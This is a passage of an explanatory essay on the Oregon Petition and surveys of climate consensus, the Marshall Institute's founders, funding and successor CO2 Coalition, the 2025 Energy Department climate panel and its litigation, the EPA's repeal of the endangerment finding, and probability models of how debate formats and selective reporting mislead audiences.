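Americans had earned about 10.6 million qualifying degrees since 1970, according to Skeptical Science's *The tricks employed by the flawed OISM Petition Project to cast doubt*, a page on a website that campaigns against climate scepticism. That would make the signers 0.3 per cent of those eligible, though the true share is probably somewhat higher because someone with three qualifying degrees is counted three times. Scholars & Rogues' *Federal employment data shows OISM climate change denying Petition Project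 tiny minority* (2015) instead compares the signers with the roughly 7.2 million people who worked in the petition's fields in 2013. This makes the share 0.44 per cent, though some signers had presumably retired.

Both figures show that 31,000 is a small number for so large a group. Neither shows how many scientists agreed with the petition, because most of them may never have seen it. The share who signed is the product of three other shares:

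signers ÷ graduates = a × g × r

where a is the share of graduates who received a card, g is the share of those who agreed with it, and r is the share of those who agreed and bothered to send it back. Suppose that a fifth of the people who agreed returned the card. If 5 per cent of graduates had received one, a result of 0.3 per cent would mean that 30 per cent of them agreed. If half of all graduates had received one, it would mean that only 3 per cent agreed.

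Robinson could have narrowed this down, but he did not report how many cards he sent or how many people wrote back to disagree. According to Whittenberger, in the later round Robinson used the mailing list of a directory of scientists, encouraged recipients to pass cards on to colleagues, and sent more to anyone who asked through the website, so nobody can calculate a response rate. Robinson nevertheless claimed that if American scientists had a consensus, it was "in opposition to" human-caused warming. His critics made a similar mistake when they implied that the other 99.7 per cent agreed with them.

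### Asking specialists and counting papers

A survey avoids some of these problems because the researcher chooses whom to ask and records who doesn't reply. Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published one in the geophysics newspaper *Eos* in 2009. They wrote to 10,257 earth scientists and received 3,146 answers. Of those who answered, 82 per cent thought human activity was a significant factor in changing the planet's temperature. Among the climatologists who published mostly on climate, 75 out of 77, or 97 per cent, thought so.

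Critics objected that 77 people are very few and that "significant" is vague enough for many sceptics to accept. If those 77 were typical of active climatologists, the true share would still very probably be above 90 per cent, so the wording is the bigger weakness. Bart Verheggen and colleagues asked a more demanding question in a 2014 survey, and about 90 per cent of the respondents with more than ten climate papers agreed that greenhouse gases were the dominant cause of recent warming.

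William Anderegg and three colleagues used signatures differently from Robinson. In a 2010 paper in the academy's *Proceedings*, they classified 1,372 climate researchers as convinced or unconvinced by the evidence for human-caused warming, based mainly on the public statements the researchers had signed and the IPCC reports they had worked on. *MHND authors table by clim* lists some of the sceptical statements, including Fred Singer's Leipzig Declaration of 1995, which 80 scientists and 25 weather forecasters signed. Anderegg's group then ranked the researchers by how many climate papers they had published, and found that between 97 and 98 per cent of the top 200 were convinced.

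Stephen Schneider, one of the authors, had helped redraft the disputed IPCC passages in Madrid. Opponents called the study a blacklist and argued that journals favour the majority, so a count of papers makes dissenters look less expert than they are. The authors replied that they had relied on positions people had taken publicly, and they conceded that publication counts are an imperfect measure of expertise. They answered the blacklist charge better than the argument about journals.

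In a 2013 study, John Cook and colleagues rated papers instead of people, reading the abstracts of 11,944 articles on global warming or global climate change from 1991 to 2011. About two-thirds took no position on the cause. Of the 4,014 that addressed it, 97.1 per cent endorsed human-caused warming. *Misconception Monday Oregon Petition Edition*, from NCSE, a group that defends science teaching, wrongly reports this as 97 per cent of all peer-reviewed climate papers. Only a third of the abstracts endorsed the idea, and only 64 stated outright that people had caused most of the warming.

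Cook's group answered that scientists seldom restate what their readers already accept. They also asked authors to rate their own full papers, and 97 per cent of the papers that took a position again endorsed human-caused warming. The economist Richard Tol argued that errors by the raters had inflated the figure and that 91 per cent was more accurate, although he did not doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supported human-caused warming. Cook's group replied, more convincingly, that his correction implied there were about 300 papers rejecting human-caused warming, and that nobody could find them.

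In 2021 Mark Lynas and colleagues drew a random sample of 3,000 from the 88,125 climate papers published since 2012. They found four sceptical papers among the 2,718 relevant ones and reported a consensus above 99 per cent. This figure is generous because it includes papers that don't address the cause of warming. Without those papers, 892 endorsed human-caused warming and four did not, which still gives 99.6 per cent. A harder objection is that a count of papers can't detect researchers who doubt the majority view but don't publish their doubts. Surveys can reach those researchers, and they also find a consensus.

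### What a list of names can establish

The petition's thousands of real signatures showed that not every American with a science degree accepted the case for Kyoto. Politicians and campaigners used it to suggest much more, and fact-checkers at Gigafact (2025) were still addressing it in April 2025.

Lists on the other side have the same limits. *Links to source documents* records more than 5,000 names on eight statements from 2009 and 2010 that defended climate science or called for action. One statement came from 255 members of the NAS, about an eighth of its membership. That doesn't mean the other seven-eighths disagreed, nor is it a poll of the academy. To make this point about lists, the National Center for Science Education (NCSE) parodied creationists' lists of scientists who doubted evolution by collecting names of scientists who accept evolution and are called Steve, or a variant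 such as Stephanie. NCSE's *Project Steve Frequently Asked Questions* puts the total at 1,488 in March 2023.

Readers can learn more from a list of signatures when the group is small and everyone in it has had the chance to sign. When 14 of the 17 members of the APS study group on beam weapons signed their open letter, readers knew how many had not signed and could reasonably conclude that most of the group objected to the Council's statement. Robinson's 31,000 signatures could not support a similar conclusion about American scientists.

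## Why did the founders do it, and who paid?

Seitz had spent years as a paid adviser to a tobacco company by the time he wrote the Oregon Petition's covering letter in 1998. Exxon began giving money to the Marshall Institute the same year. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, the founders' best-known critics, argue in *Merchants of Doubt* that the founders acted from political conviction, not because industry had bought their opinions. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen puts more weight on the physicists' fading prestige, and the founders said that they simply disagreed with the science.

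### From anticommunism to climate

Oreskes and Conway describe the founders as cold warriors who came to see environmental regulation as a step towards socialism. Their central claim is that after the Cold War the founders "looked for a new great threat" and settled on environmentalism, as quoted in *Roundtable Review of Merchants of Doubt* (Hamblin, Weart and colleagues, 2011), in which several historians discuss the book and Oreskes and Conway reply.

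Seitz's anticommunism is well documented. In February 1950, weeks after President Truman announced the hydrogen bomb programme, Seitz discussed the weapon on national radio with Hans Bethe, who later opposed him over missile defence. In an essay that spring he urged physicists to do military work, asking who would "feel sinless" after standing by while Western culture was overwhelmed. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes* cites both, along with Seitz's 1953 article "Offensive or Defensive Weapons" and a 1968 *New York Times* profile headlined "Militant Physicist".

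Spencer Weart, a historian of physics and one of the reviewers in Hamblin and colleagues, traces the physicists' quarrel to the same decision about the hydrogen bomb. They split into left and right over it, then again over fallout, missile defence and Vietnam, which divided even JASON, the advisory group for which Nierenberg had worked on climate. Many scientists also thought the opposition to nuclear power was misguided, and Weart thinks this probably helped to turn the founders against environmentalism. If so, their move from missile defence to climate was less abrupt than it looks. The UCS had made its name by criticising the safety of nuclear reactors, so the founders had faced much the same opponents throughout.

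The founders' long-standing dislike of environmental regulation explains the timing better than a search for a new enemy to replace the Soviet Union. The institute's solar report came out in late 1989, two years before the Soviet Union broke up. In February 1987 Jastrow had warned in *National Review* that within five years the Soviet Union would be able to dominate the world without firing a shot. And in 1983 Nierenberg had helped to tone down the summary of a report on acid rain to suit the Reagan administration. Weart finds the documents on this convincing, though he adds that the change did not fool the press.

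Neil Maher, another of the reviewers, accepts that the founders sowed doubt but isn't sure why. "Maybe, but maybe not," he writes of the claim that they saw regulation as creeping communism. He thinks the book leaves this argument mostly to its last chapter and gives too little evidence for it. His objection is fair, because free-market beliefs can't explain the campaign for SDI, a vast federal programme, and Oreskes and Conway themselves struggled to name what the founders believed. In their reply they reject "libertarian" and "classical liberal", because Jastrow had set up a NASA laboratory and Nierenberg had sought hundreds of millions of federal dollars for Scripps. They think "neoliberal" is closer, but prefer the financier George Soros's term "market fundamentalist", for people who believe in markets so strongly that they can't accept evidence of market failure. Jastrow's complaint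 to reporters about the "anti-business ideology" of people who predicted steady warming fits that description, but a single remark is weak evidence that he held such beliefs.

Ronald Doel, also in Hamblin and colleagues, warned against sorting people too neatly. In the 1980s the geochemist J. Laurence Kulp wrote a reassuring report on acid rain. *Merchants of Doubt* mentions that his colleagues called him a "theochemist" because of his religious views. Doel pointed out that graduate students had coined the name decades earlier, and that Kulp had gone on to defend carbon dating and evolution against fellow evangelicals. Doel agreed that the acid rain report was misleading, but he thought historians knew too little about which risks such men feared most, and why. Oreskes and Conway answered that people's sense of risk comes largely from their political and religious beliefs.

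Mark Carey complained that the book looks for political and financial pressures on only one side, although other scientists also need grants and peer reviewers have rivalries of their own. Fred Singer had already used that suspicion to attack scientists in 1989, when he suggested that those who warned about the ozone layer were chasing "prestige, more grants for research" and press conferences. Oreskes and Conway replied that peer review is fallible but far better than the alternative, and they conceded that everyone, scientists included, more readily accepts evidence that suits their outlook. The missile-defence dispute supports Carey, because the UCS physicists disliked SDI, which probably made them slower to question their estimate of a 40,000-ton accelerator.

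### A physicist elite in decline

Lahsen did fieldwork among American scientists involved in climate research and politics, and in 2008 published a study of the founders as a "trio" of physicists. In her summary, included in *New Paper on Climate Contrarians by Myanna Lahsen* (Pielke, 2008), she suggests that the three men joined the backlash against environmentalism to defend their understanding of science, of modernity and of themselves as an elite, after American science and society had changed.

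Seitz's career fits this well. He recalled that while he was president of the NAS, many members were deeply hostile to the Johnson administration over Vietnam, though the academy had to work with it. At Rockefeller University, faculty members tried to take power away from him. In 1976 the university had a public row over tenure, and a renowned group of philosophers and logicians broke up under pressure from his budget. He retired in 1978. In a 1982 interview he told Weart that the Vietnam War had helped create an "anti-science and anti-technology mood", which he traced to unrest among the young in 1959. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes* collects this material with obvious hostility, but the interview took place two years before the institute existed, so Seitz was not making excuses for it.

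Lahsen's explanation fits Nierenberg less well. He ran Scripps until 1986 and, as Carey mentions, could have become head of the National Science Foundation. The explanation also doesn't show why other physicists of that generation took the opposite side. Bethe had led the theoretical work on the wartime atomic bomb and had as much prestige to lose as Seitz, yet he spent the 1980s opposing SDI. Losing standing may have made the founders angrier, but their politics better explain which side they took.

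### Did they believe what they wrote?

The founders and their defenders said the disputes were about science, and they had some grounds. Jastrow had found real errors in the UCS report, and in 1990 even the IPCC did not claim that greenhouse gases had caused the warming so far. Oreskes and Conway accept that some uncertainties were legitimate.

Jonathan Gilligan, a reader who commented on Lahsen's summary, recalled a test that Harvey Brooks had proposed in the mid-1980s for telling scientific disputes from political ones. Brooks would ask each participant what evidence would convince them that they were wrong. If the two sides could agree on a standard of proof, research could settle the dispute; otherwise it was political. Another reader replied with conditions that he admitted looked ridiculous. He wanted weather models to be 95 per cent accurate for every hour and every place on earth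 for at least ten years, and climate models to be as accurate for thirty.

The founders set a much more reasonable standard in 1989, when they asked for three to five years of work on better computers. Six years later the IPCC reported a human influence on the climate. Seitz responded by attacking how the authors had revised the chapter. In 1998 he endorsed an article that relied on satellite records of cooling, and he did not change his mind when a correction turned the cooling into warming. He was still disputing the case for man-made warming in 2006, when he was 94. By Brooks's test, the disagreement had become political, at least for Seitz, no later than the mid-1990s.

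That doesn't mean the founders lied. Jastrow said the UCS made mistakes because physicists check an answer less carefully when they expected it, and that could explain the founders' own sunspot curve at least as well. It less easily explains why they took only one panel from Hansen's graph, because the better-fitting curves were in the same figure.

### Seitz and the tobacco companies

Seitz worked for the tobacco industry before the institute existed. *Frederick Seitz*, a profile on the lobbying-research website SourceWatch, dates his contract with the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds to 1976, but the renewal letter it cites refers to an agreement of 12 July 1978, the year he retired from Rockefeller. He became the principal scientific adviser to the company's medical research programme. According to a 2006 *Vanity Fair* article, he helped to distribute $45 million, and Reynolds paid him about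 $585,000 in all. His pay included $65,000 for six months' work in 1986, when he also chaired the Marshall Institute. Seitz admitted in the article, "They didn't want us looking at the health effects of cigarette smoking." According to SourceWatch, Reynolds nevertheless used the programme's results to claim that the evidence on those effects was inconclusive.

Many respectable institutions took tobacco money at the time. *When Researchers Accept Funding from the Tobacco Industry* (2024), a much older article since put online, lists Harvard, Yale and Johns Hopkins among the institutions where the Council for Tobacco Research, an industry body, paid for projects. It quotes a pathologist who said that Rockefeller had once not wanted the Council's money, but that no university or research institute turned it down any more. By then Rockefeller had a Reynolds research fellowship. Seitz's contract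 was therefore less unusual than it seems today. The industry did have its own interests in funding research, and in 1992 a federal judge quoted internal memos that described the Council as a "front" and a "shield".

In early 1994 the institute published Seitz's paper *Global warming and ozone hole controversies*. He questioned whether CFCs, the chemicals then common in refrigerators, were the greatest threat to the ozone layer. He also wrote that there was "no good scientific evidence" that moderate exposure to second-hand smoke was truly dangerous under normal circumstances. A year earlier the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had classed second-hand smoke as a human carcinogen and estimated that it killed about 3,000 Americans a year, or roughly one person in 85,000. Seitz could have argued that this risk was small, but he claimed instead that there was no good evidence for it. The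 case against him was stronger still on ozone. In 1995 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, who had worked out how CFCs could destroy ozone, shared the Nobel Prize in chemistry with Paul Crutzen.

Philip Morris, a competitor of Reynolds, soon began to promote the paper. On 1 March 1994 Thomas Borelli, a manager there, reported that he had started a strategy to publicise it, and that the paper would help challenge the EPA's findings at home and abroad. A lobbying firm working for the company hoped to get federal agencies to respond to Seitz's conclusions, and eventually to make the EPA reopen its assessment. SourceWatch cites a memo from December 1993 for this plan, so the lobbyists may have known about the paper before it was published. It cites no evidence that a tobacco company commissioned the paper. Still, Seitz had earned more than half a million dollars from Reynolds, so he had a conflict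 of interest when he wrote about smoking that he did not have when he wrote about sunspots.

*Merchants of Smear*, the National Association of Scholars' attack on the film version of *Merchants of Doubt*, calls the link between tobacco and climate doubt "tenuous" and says it depends almost entirely on analogy. (The association is a conservative group of academics, unconnected with the National Academy of Sciences.) The claim is wrong about Seitz, who disputed the dangers of second-hand smoke and of global warming in the same paper. It is stronger for the other two founders, Jastrow and Nierenberg. Maher mentions only military and weapons ties for them, but describes Seitz and Singer as consultants to big business, including tobacco.

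### The oil money came later

Conservative foundations, including the Sarah Scaife and John M. Olin foundations, supported the institute in its early years. Exxon, which became ExxonMobil in 1999, gave it $715,000 between 1998 and 2008, or about $65,000 a year, as much as Reynolds had paid Seitz for six months. If the institute's annual budget was close to the $1.1 million it spent in its last financial year, the company covered about 6 per cent of it. The institute also took money from carmakers and other oil companies, so industry's full share was larger.

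The founders took their position on climate well before the first of these Exxon payments in 1998. In their reply to the reviewers, Oreskes and Conway date it to Nierenberg's 1983 academy report, six years before the first coordinated corporate campaign against carbon limits that they could find. But that date depends on their reading of the report, which evidence from Nierenberg's son makes doubtful. Without that reading, the founders' climate campaign began in 1989, the same year as the corporate one. The founders published their argument about the sun that year, so the Exxon payments can't have inspired it. Earlier industry money is harder to rule out, because Jastrow was already writing to the American Petroleum Institute in 1991.

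Seitz was an odd spokesman for oil. In 2006 he told the television programme *Frontline* that the country needed nuclear power because it had more control over the cost.

By 1998 the institute was working directly with the oil industry. Its executive director, Jeffrey Salmon, helped the American Petroleum Institute develop a strategy of stressing the uncertainty of climate science. Matthew Crawford, who had trained as a political philosopher, became executive director in September 2001. He left after five months, saying that the institute was "fonder of some facts than others", and opened a motorcycle repair shop. He later wrote that his arguments about global warming there "just happened to coincide" with the views of the oil companies paying for the institute. ASCD's *Shop Class as Soulcraft*, a review of his book for educators, quotes this as a description of his job, but Crawford had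 written that it was only part of the job. He also did not attribute the institute's positions to money alone, writing that they served interests that were "ideological or material".

William O'Keefe, the chief executive, had been a senior official of the American Petroleum Institute. He told the *Washington Times* in 2007 that no self-respecting think tank "would accept money to support preconceived notions". He added that the institute had never said global warming wasn't real. That was true of the 1989 report, but it did not answer the complaint about money. Also in 2007, the UCS, the institute's original opponent, called it a "clearinghouse for global warming contrarians".

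Crawford had seen the institute from the inside, though only briefly, and O'Keefe had an interest in keeping its donors. But a company doesn't have to change anyone's mind if it can find people who already agree with it and help them publish. The institute opposed limits on fossil fuels both before and after Exxon's payments began, so the money probably helped it say more of what it already believed. ExxonMobil stopped funding the institute in 2008, along with several similar groups.

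## Why did the institute close, and what followed it?

The Marshall Institute closed in September 2015 because it ran out of money. In the year to October 2015 it took in $309,750 and spent $1,086,309, according to its tax filing. *Think tank that cast doubt on climate change science morphs into smaller* (Vaidyanathan, 2015) reports that the 2014 filing showed revenue of $319,092 and spending of close to half a million dollars. Revenue therefore hardly fell in the final year. Most of the donors had already gone, and the last deficit was so large because spending doubled, perhaps partly because of the cost of closing.

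William Happer, an emeritus physicist at Princeton and the institute's last chairman, blamed the closure on the institute's position on climate. He told Vaidyanathan that foundations which would normally have paid for defence research refused "because of the Marshall name being associated with climate". He said fossil fuel companies had also stopped giving because of the bad press. (Greenpeace counted payments from ExxonMobil until at least 2011, although they are usually said to have ended in 2008.) Happer shared the institute's views on climate and had no reason to exaggerate the harm they had done it, though a chairman may prefer to blame his institute's reputation rather than its work. All three founders, whose names had first made the institute matter, had also died by the spring of 2008.

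### Who took over the work

In the summer of 2015 the board decided to keep only the climate programme. It laid off the national security researchers and gave their intellectual property to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a much larger Washington think tank. CSIS also took over Missilethreat.com, a website supporting missile defence that the institute had run since 2012. CSIS wanted nothing to do with the climate programme and, according to Happer, announced this in a press release. He thought the announcement would help CSIS raise money.

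The climate work went to the CO2 Coalition, which Happer founded that August with Roger Cohen and Rodney Nichols. William O'Keefe, the institute's chief executive, took the same job there. DeSmog's *Will Happer Rebrands George C. Marshall Institute As CO2 Coalition* (2016) counted 18 people in the new group, 15 of whom had signed a letter Happer organised to support Representative Lamar Smith in his dispute with NOAA, the government's weather and ocean agency. "Rebrands" is a fair description of what happened to the leadership and the climate programme, but work on the institute's original subject had moved elsewhere.

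Gregory Wrightstone is now the Coalition's executive director. In 2023 the physicist John Clauser joined the board, a year after sharing a Nobel Prize for experiments on quantum entanglement. The prize made him a source of credibility for the Coalition, as Seitz had been for the institute.

In its first four years the CO2 Coalition received more than $1 million from foundations that support conservative causes and from energy industry officials. The coal company Peabody paid it in return for Happer's testimony at a Minnesota hearing on the cost of carbon emissions. Happer confirmed this after Greenpeace activists, posing as consultants to an energy company, asked him for a report on the benefits of carbon dioxide. He suggested that they donate to the Coalition and, when they asked for anonymity, send the money through DonorsTrust, a conservative fund. He insisted that he had told Peabody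 only what he believed, saying, "I don't care what they think." That is probably true, but readers of the testimony would still have wanted to know who had paid for it.

### From doubting the warming to welcoming the gas

The institute's founders had blamed the sun for most of the warming and asked the government to wait for better forecasts. The CO2 Coalition, whose motto is "Carbon Dioxide is Essential for Life", instead told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, in 2021 that there was no climate crisis and no evidence that there would be one. It added that carbon dioxide "is not toxic and does no harm".

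The Oregon Petition had already praised the effect of carbon dioxide on plants, but the Coalition made this secondary argument its main one. The solar theory failed when the planet kept warming under a weaker sun. That evidence doesn't refute the claim that carbon dioxide is beneficial, because someone who believes it can accept that people have raised the level of the gas and even that it warms the planet a little. But the Coalition has to show that the benefits exceed the harm, whereas doubters need only point to gaps in the evidence.

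Most scientists object to this. David Lobell, who studies agriculture at Stanford, told the climate news site Carbon Brief that researchers widely acknowledge the direct benefits of carbon dioxide, and that the question is whether these are big enough to offset the losses from a changing climate. In the longer version reprinted by Skeptical Science, he said many studies have found that the net effect is negative, even for the United States.

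Heat and drought could easily cancel the increases in wheat yields that the petition's article cited, which were 10 per cent on well-watered land and 23 per cent on dry land. If they then cut the yield by 9 per cent, the first gain would disappear, because 1.10 × 0.91 is almost exactly 1. A cut of 19 per cent would cancel the second. Higher yields also do not compensate people for coastal flooding. The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, objected in its *DOE Climate Science Report Comments* (2025) to the assumptions that greening is always good, happens equally everywhere and will continue indefinitely.

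### Five authors for the Energy Department

Happer joined the staff of the National Security Council in September 2018, during Donald Trump's first term. He tried to set up a federal panel to challenge the government's climate assessments, but left a year later without getting it started.

In 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, convened a similar group. Its members were John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. Spencer (2025) wrote in *The DOE Scientific Report Underpinning the EPA’s Decision to Reconsider the 2009* that Wright had asked them for a report "a few months ago". The report, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, came out on 29 July 2025.

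Two of the five had ties to the institute or its successor. McKitrick, an economist, had been a contributing writer for the institute, and the CO2 Coalition listed Spencer among its people in 2016. Histories of the institute that mention McKitrick record no position there for Christy, Curry or Koonin, but Christy and Spencer had produced the satellite temperature record that the institute's founders relied on in 1992. Koonin, a physicist, had been an Energy Department under secretary in the Obama administration. None of the five had founded or run either organisation, so the panel is better evidence that the institute's practice had spread than that its members had taken over policy.

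The findings combined old and new arguments. According to the Department of Energy's summary, *Climate*, the panel concludes that warming from carbon dioxide appears to do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and that aggressive policies against it could do more harm than good. It finds no support in American records for claims that hurricanes, tornadoes, floods and droughts have become more frequent or intense. It expects any effect of US policy on the global climate to be "undetectably small" and long delayed. The panel also returned to the argument about the sun. It thought the sun's contribution to warming in the late twentieth century might be underestimated, according to DieselNet's *US DOE releases critical review of GHG emission impact on US climate*.

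The panel was more careful than the Coalition about carbon dioxide itself. The Department of Energy's *Federal Register Notice Climate Report July 2025* (2025) credits the gas with "greening" the planet and raising farm output, but also says that it makes the oceans less alkaline, which may be harmful. Lobell complained that the authors had listed the benefit to crops without working out the net effect. He added that their numbers for the benefit came mainly from co2science.org, a website devoted to the advantages of carbon dioxide. That is a narrow source for a government report, though the numbers may still be right.

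### The scientists' answer

Within about five weeks, Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University and Robert Kopp of Rutgers had organised a reply. It had 450 pages and more than 85 authors, according to Kaplan (2025) in *Pamela McElwee and Robert Kopp*. In their summary in *Climate Experts’ Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, Dessler and Kopp wrote that evidence of human-caused warming and its dangers had grown stronger since 2009, and that the five authors had failed to represent it. In a statement quoted in Inside Climate News' *Dozens of Scientists Call DOE Climate Report ‘Fundamentally Incorrect’*, Dessler accused the panel of using long-rejected ideas, misrepresenting research and leaving out important facts.

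The reviewers also complained about how the department produced the report. The five took four months, The Japan Times (2025) reported, whereas comprehensive assessments usually take years and involve hundreds of experts and several rounds of public review. The department answered that its own researchers and staff from the national laboratories had reviewed the text internally, and it invited public comments after publication. Outside scientists could therefore criticise the report only after the government had begun to use it.

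Readers can't tell from the number of authors what share of the field agreed, any more than they could from the Oregon Petition's signatures, but they can compare the authors' chapters with the panel's claims one at a time. The editors, Dessler and Kopp (2025), made a weaker argument in the conclusions they posted on the website of *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, where they compared the panel's approach to the tobacco industry's. The comparison may describe a method of argument, but it implies bad faith, which a review of the evidence can't establish.

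Koonin said he had not yet read the review in detail but that it looked like "exactly the kind of discussion" he had hoped for. In her blog post *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, Curry (2025) was less gracious about the wider reaction, describing "whining and posturing" by climate scientists and professional societies. She asked whether the American Meteorological Society, which had criticised the report, wanted research budgets cut further, and suggested that it try working with the administration. Scientists who depend on federal grants could easily read that as a warning, whatever she intended.

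In September 2025 the National Academies, which include Seitz's old academy, published their own review, *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare*. Its committee concluded that the government had been right in 2009 to find that greenhouse gases threaten health and welfare, and that the evidence had since become stronger. In 1998 the academy's Council only had to disown a private mailing, but by 2025 the smaller group had official standing, so the academies were contradicting a government department.

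### The panel in court

The UCS, the institute's first opponent, and the Environmental Defense Fund, another advocacy group, sued on 12 August 2025 under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Congress passed the act to prevent secret or biased outside influence on federal decisions, according to The Wildlife Society. The act requires committees to be fairly balanced and to open their meetings and records to the public. The plaintiffs said that Wright had quietly picked five sceptics to justify a decision the government had already made.

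The government replied that the panel fell under an exception for groups that meet to exchange facts or information with an official. Judge William Young rejected this argument on 17 September, according to the Climate Litigation Database's record of *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. He held that the five had given the government advice on climate policy and had not merely reviewed the literature. But he refused to order the immediate release of their records, because the plaintiffs had not shown they would suffer irreparable harm without them.

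Young ordered the government to produce the records that December, and in January he made it name the federal employees who had commented on the draft. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, he reasoned that the public had been shut out of the process, so its interest in knowing who took part outweighed the employees' privacy. On 30 January 2026 he entered a judgment that the panel had been subject to the act all along. Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes him as finding the violations "established as a matter of law".

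The same press release calls the report "dangerously slanted", but that is the plaintiffs' opinion. Young ruled on how the Energy Department had set up and run the panel, and accepted that releasing the records had remedied the harm. He dismissed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the department had broken the act. The plaintiffs also wanted him to stop the government from relying on the report, but he did not.

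### The endangerment finding

The government had wanted the report for a decision about the EPA's endangerment finding. In 2007, in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act and told the EPA to determine whether they endanger the public. In 2009 the EPA found that six greenhouse gases, including carbon dioxide and methane, endanger the public. The finding became the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles and supported most other climate rules under the act.

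The EPA proposed to rescind it on the day the Energy Department published the report, and cited the report in its proposal. The agency wrote that even marginal increases in carbon dioxide have "substantial beneficial impacts on plant growth", as quoted in Skeptical Science's *Fact-checking a Trump administration claim about climate change and crops*. Ten years after the Marshall Institute closed, the proposal included the argument that its successor, the Coalition, had adopted. The Coalition was not necessarily the source, since the argument was old and the panel had also made it.

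The agency put much less weight on the science in its final rule. On 12 February 2026, two weeks after Young's judgment, it repealed the finding and every federal greenhouse gas standard for motor vehicles. Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* says the agency justified the repeal mainly on legal grounds, arguing that the Clean Air Act does not allow it to set vehicle standards to deal with global climate change. The agency cited two recent Supreme Court decisions that limit what regulators can do without clear instructions from Congress. A court could uphold this reasoning without deciding whether the five authors were right.

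One of their themes did survive, as the EPA also said that regulating vehicle emissions would be futile because it would affect the climate so little. The panel had said much the same of US policy in general. Opponents have asked the agency to reconsider because it never gave the public a chance to comment on the modelling behind this claim.

The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby, where O'Keefe had once been a senior official, did not fight to overturn the finding, according to Nilsen (2026), in *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate*. Lawyers told her that oil companies feared a patchwork of state laws and many lawsuits if federal regulation disappeared. Jody Freeman of Harvard Law School, a former climate official under Obama, thought industry wanted a weak EPA with weak rules. Other businesses are more enthusiastic about overturning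 the finding, and a trade association of refiners has joined the court case on the agency's side.

Seventeen health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington on 18 February 2026. A coalition that included 24 states followed in March, and 25 other states asked to join the case in the EPA's defence. In the most recent order in the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*, dated 5 October 2026, the judges refused to suspend the repeal during the case, as young petitioners had requested, or to pause the case while the EPA considers requests to reconsider the repeal. They gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their written arguments. The repeal remains in force, and the court has yet to rule on whether it is lawful. Freeman and other lawyers say that if the Supreme Court accepts the EPA's reading of the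 Clean Air Act, only Congress could restore the agency's power to regulate greenhouse gases.

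## How does a small rival body weaken trust in a larger one?

The institute's first board had four members, and the Energy Department's 2025 panel had five. Both groups contradicted bodies that could call on hundreds of specialists, but people following the dispute in the news were likely to hear one speaker from each side. A simple probability calculation shows how much this format can hide.

### One expert from each side

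Suppose that a listener has no idea how many experts in a field accept some claim, and treats every share from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. She then hears from a random sample of them. If a of them agree with the claim and d disagree, her best estimate of the share who agree is

(a + 1) ÷ (a + d + 2)

After she hears from one expert on each side, her estimate is 2 ÷ 4, or 50 per cent. If she learns instead that 97 out of 100 experts agree, it is 98 ÷ 102, or about 96 per cent.

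The formula works only if someone picked the experts at random, and a producer who wants a debate doesn't do that. When 97 per cent of a field agree, two experts drawn at random will disagree about once in 17 programmes. A producer who always books one expert from each side gets a disagreement every time, however the field is divided, so a listener learns only that at least one dissenter exists. In a field of 10,000 researchers, 1 per cent dissent means 100 dissenters, enough for a weekly programme to book a different one each week for almost two years.

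A listener who allows for this keeps her earlier estimate, but if she forgets it, she grows more confident in a false one. After ten such programmes the formula still gives 50 per cent, but she is now fairly sure that the true share lies between 30 and 70 per cent. If she then learns that 97 out of 100 experts agree, and simply adds them to the twenty she has heard, her estimate becomes 108 ÷ 122, or 89 per cent.

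A rival expert body makes it easy for the producer to find an opposing guest, because it offers people with impressive titles who can be relied on to disagree. The larger body can't correct the impression by sending a better speaker, since it still gets only one guest. A listener might notice that the same few dissenters keep appearing, or that they come from other fields, and conclude that the producer had few to choose from, but only if she followed the subject closely.

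The same format also helps minorities who are right. In early 1972 the UCS consisted of little more than Kendall and Ford. They would hardly have been heard on reactor safety if reporters had given each side space according to how many experts it had.

### Misleading people with real results

A group can also mislead people by selecting findings instead of speakers. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer model of this, based on the tobacco industry's methods. Imaginary scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. The new one is in fact better, and works 55 per cent of the time in a typical run. Each round, every scientist who favours the new treatment tries it on, say, ten patients and shares the result with colleagues. Policy makers do no tests and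 start out sceptical. They listen to some of the scientists and also to a propagandist, who invents no results but passes on every one that happened to favour the old treatment.

A policy maker who sees a result multiplies her odds that the new treatment is better by

(0.55 ÷ 0.45)^(successes − failures)

On average, successes outnumber failures by one in a study of ten patients. By chance, though, failures outnumber successes in about 26 per cent of studies, by an average of three. When 20 scientists are testing the new treatment, each round produces about five such studies, which together contain about 16 more failures than successes. A policy maker who listens to ten of the scientists gets a surplus of only ten successes from them, so she moves towards the wrong answer while the scientists move towards the right one. To offset the 16 extra failures, she would have to listen to about 16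 of the 20 scientists.

The simulations showed the same pattern. With these settings, the scientists became almost certain of the truth, while policy makers who consulted only some of them came to believe the opposite. Much of this is due to double counting, because a policy maker may count a study once when the scientist reports it and again when the propagandist does. If she recognised the duplicates, she would need to hear from only about nine scientists to break even. When Weatherall and colleagues ran the model without double counting, the propagandist had a smaller effect, but it did not disappear.

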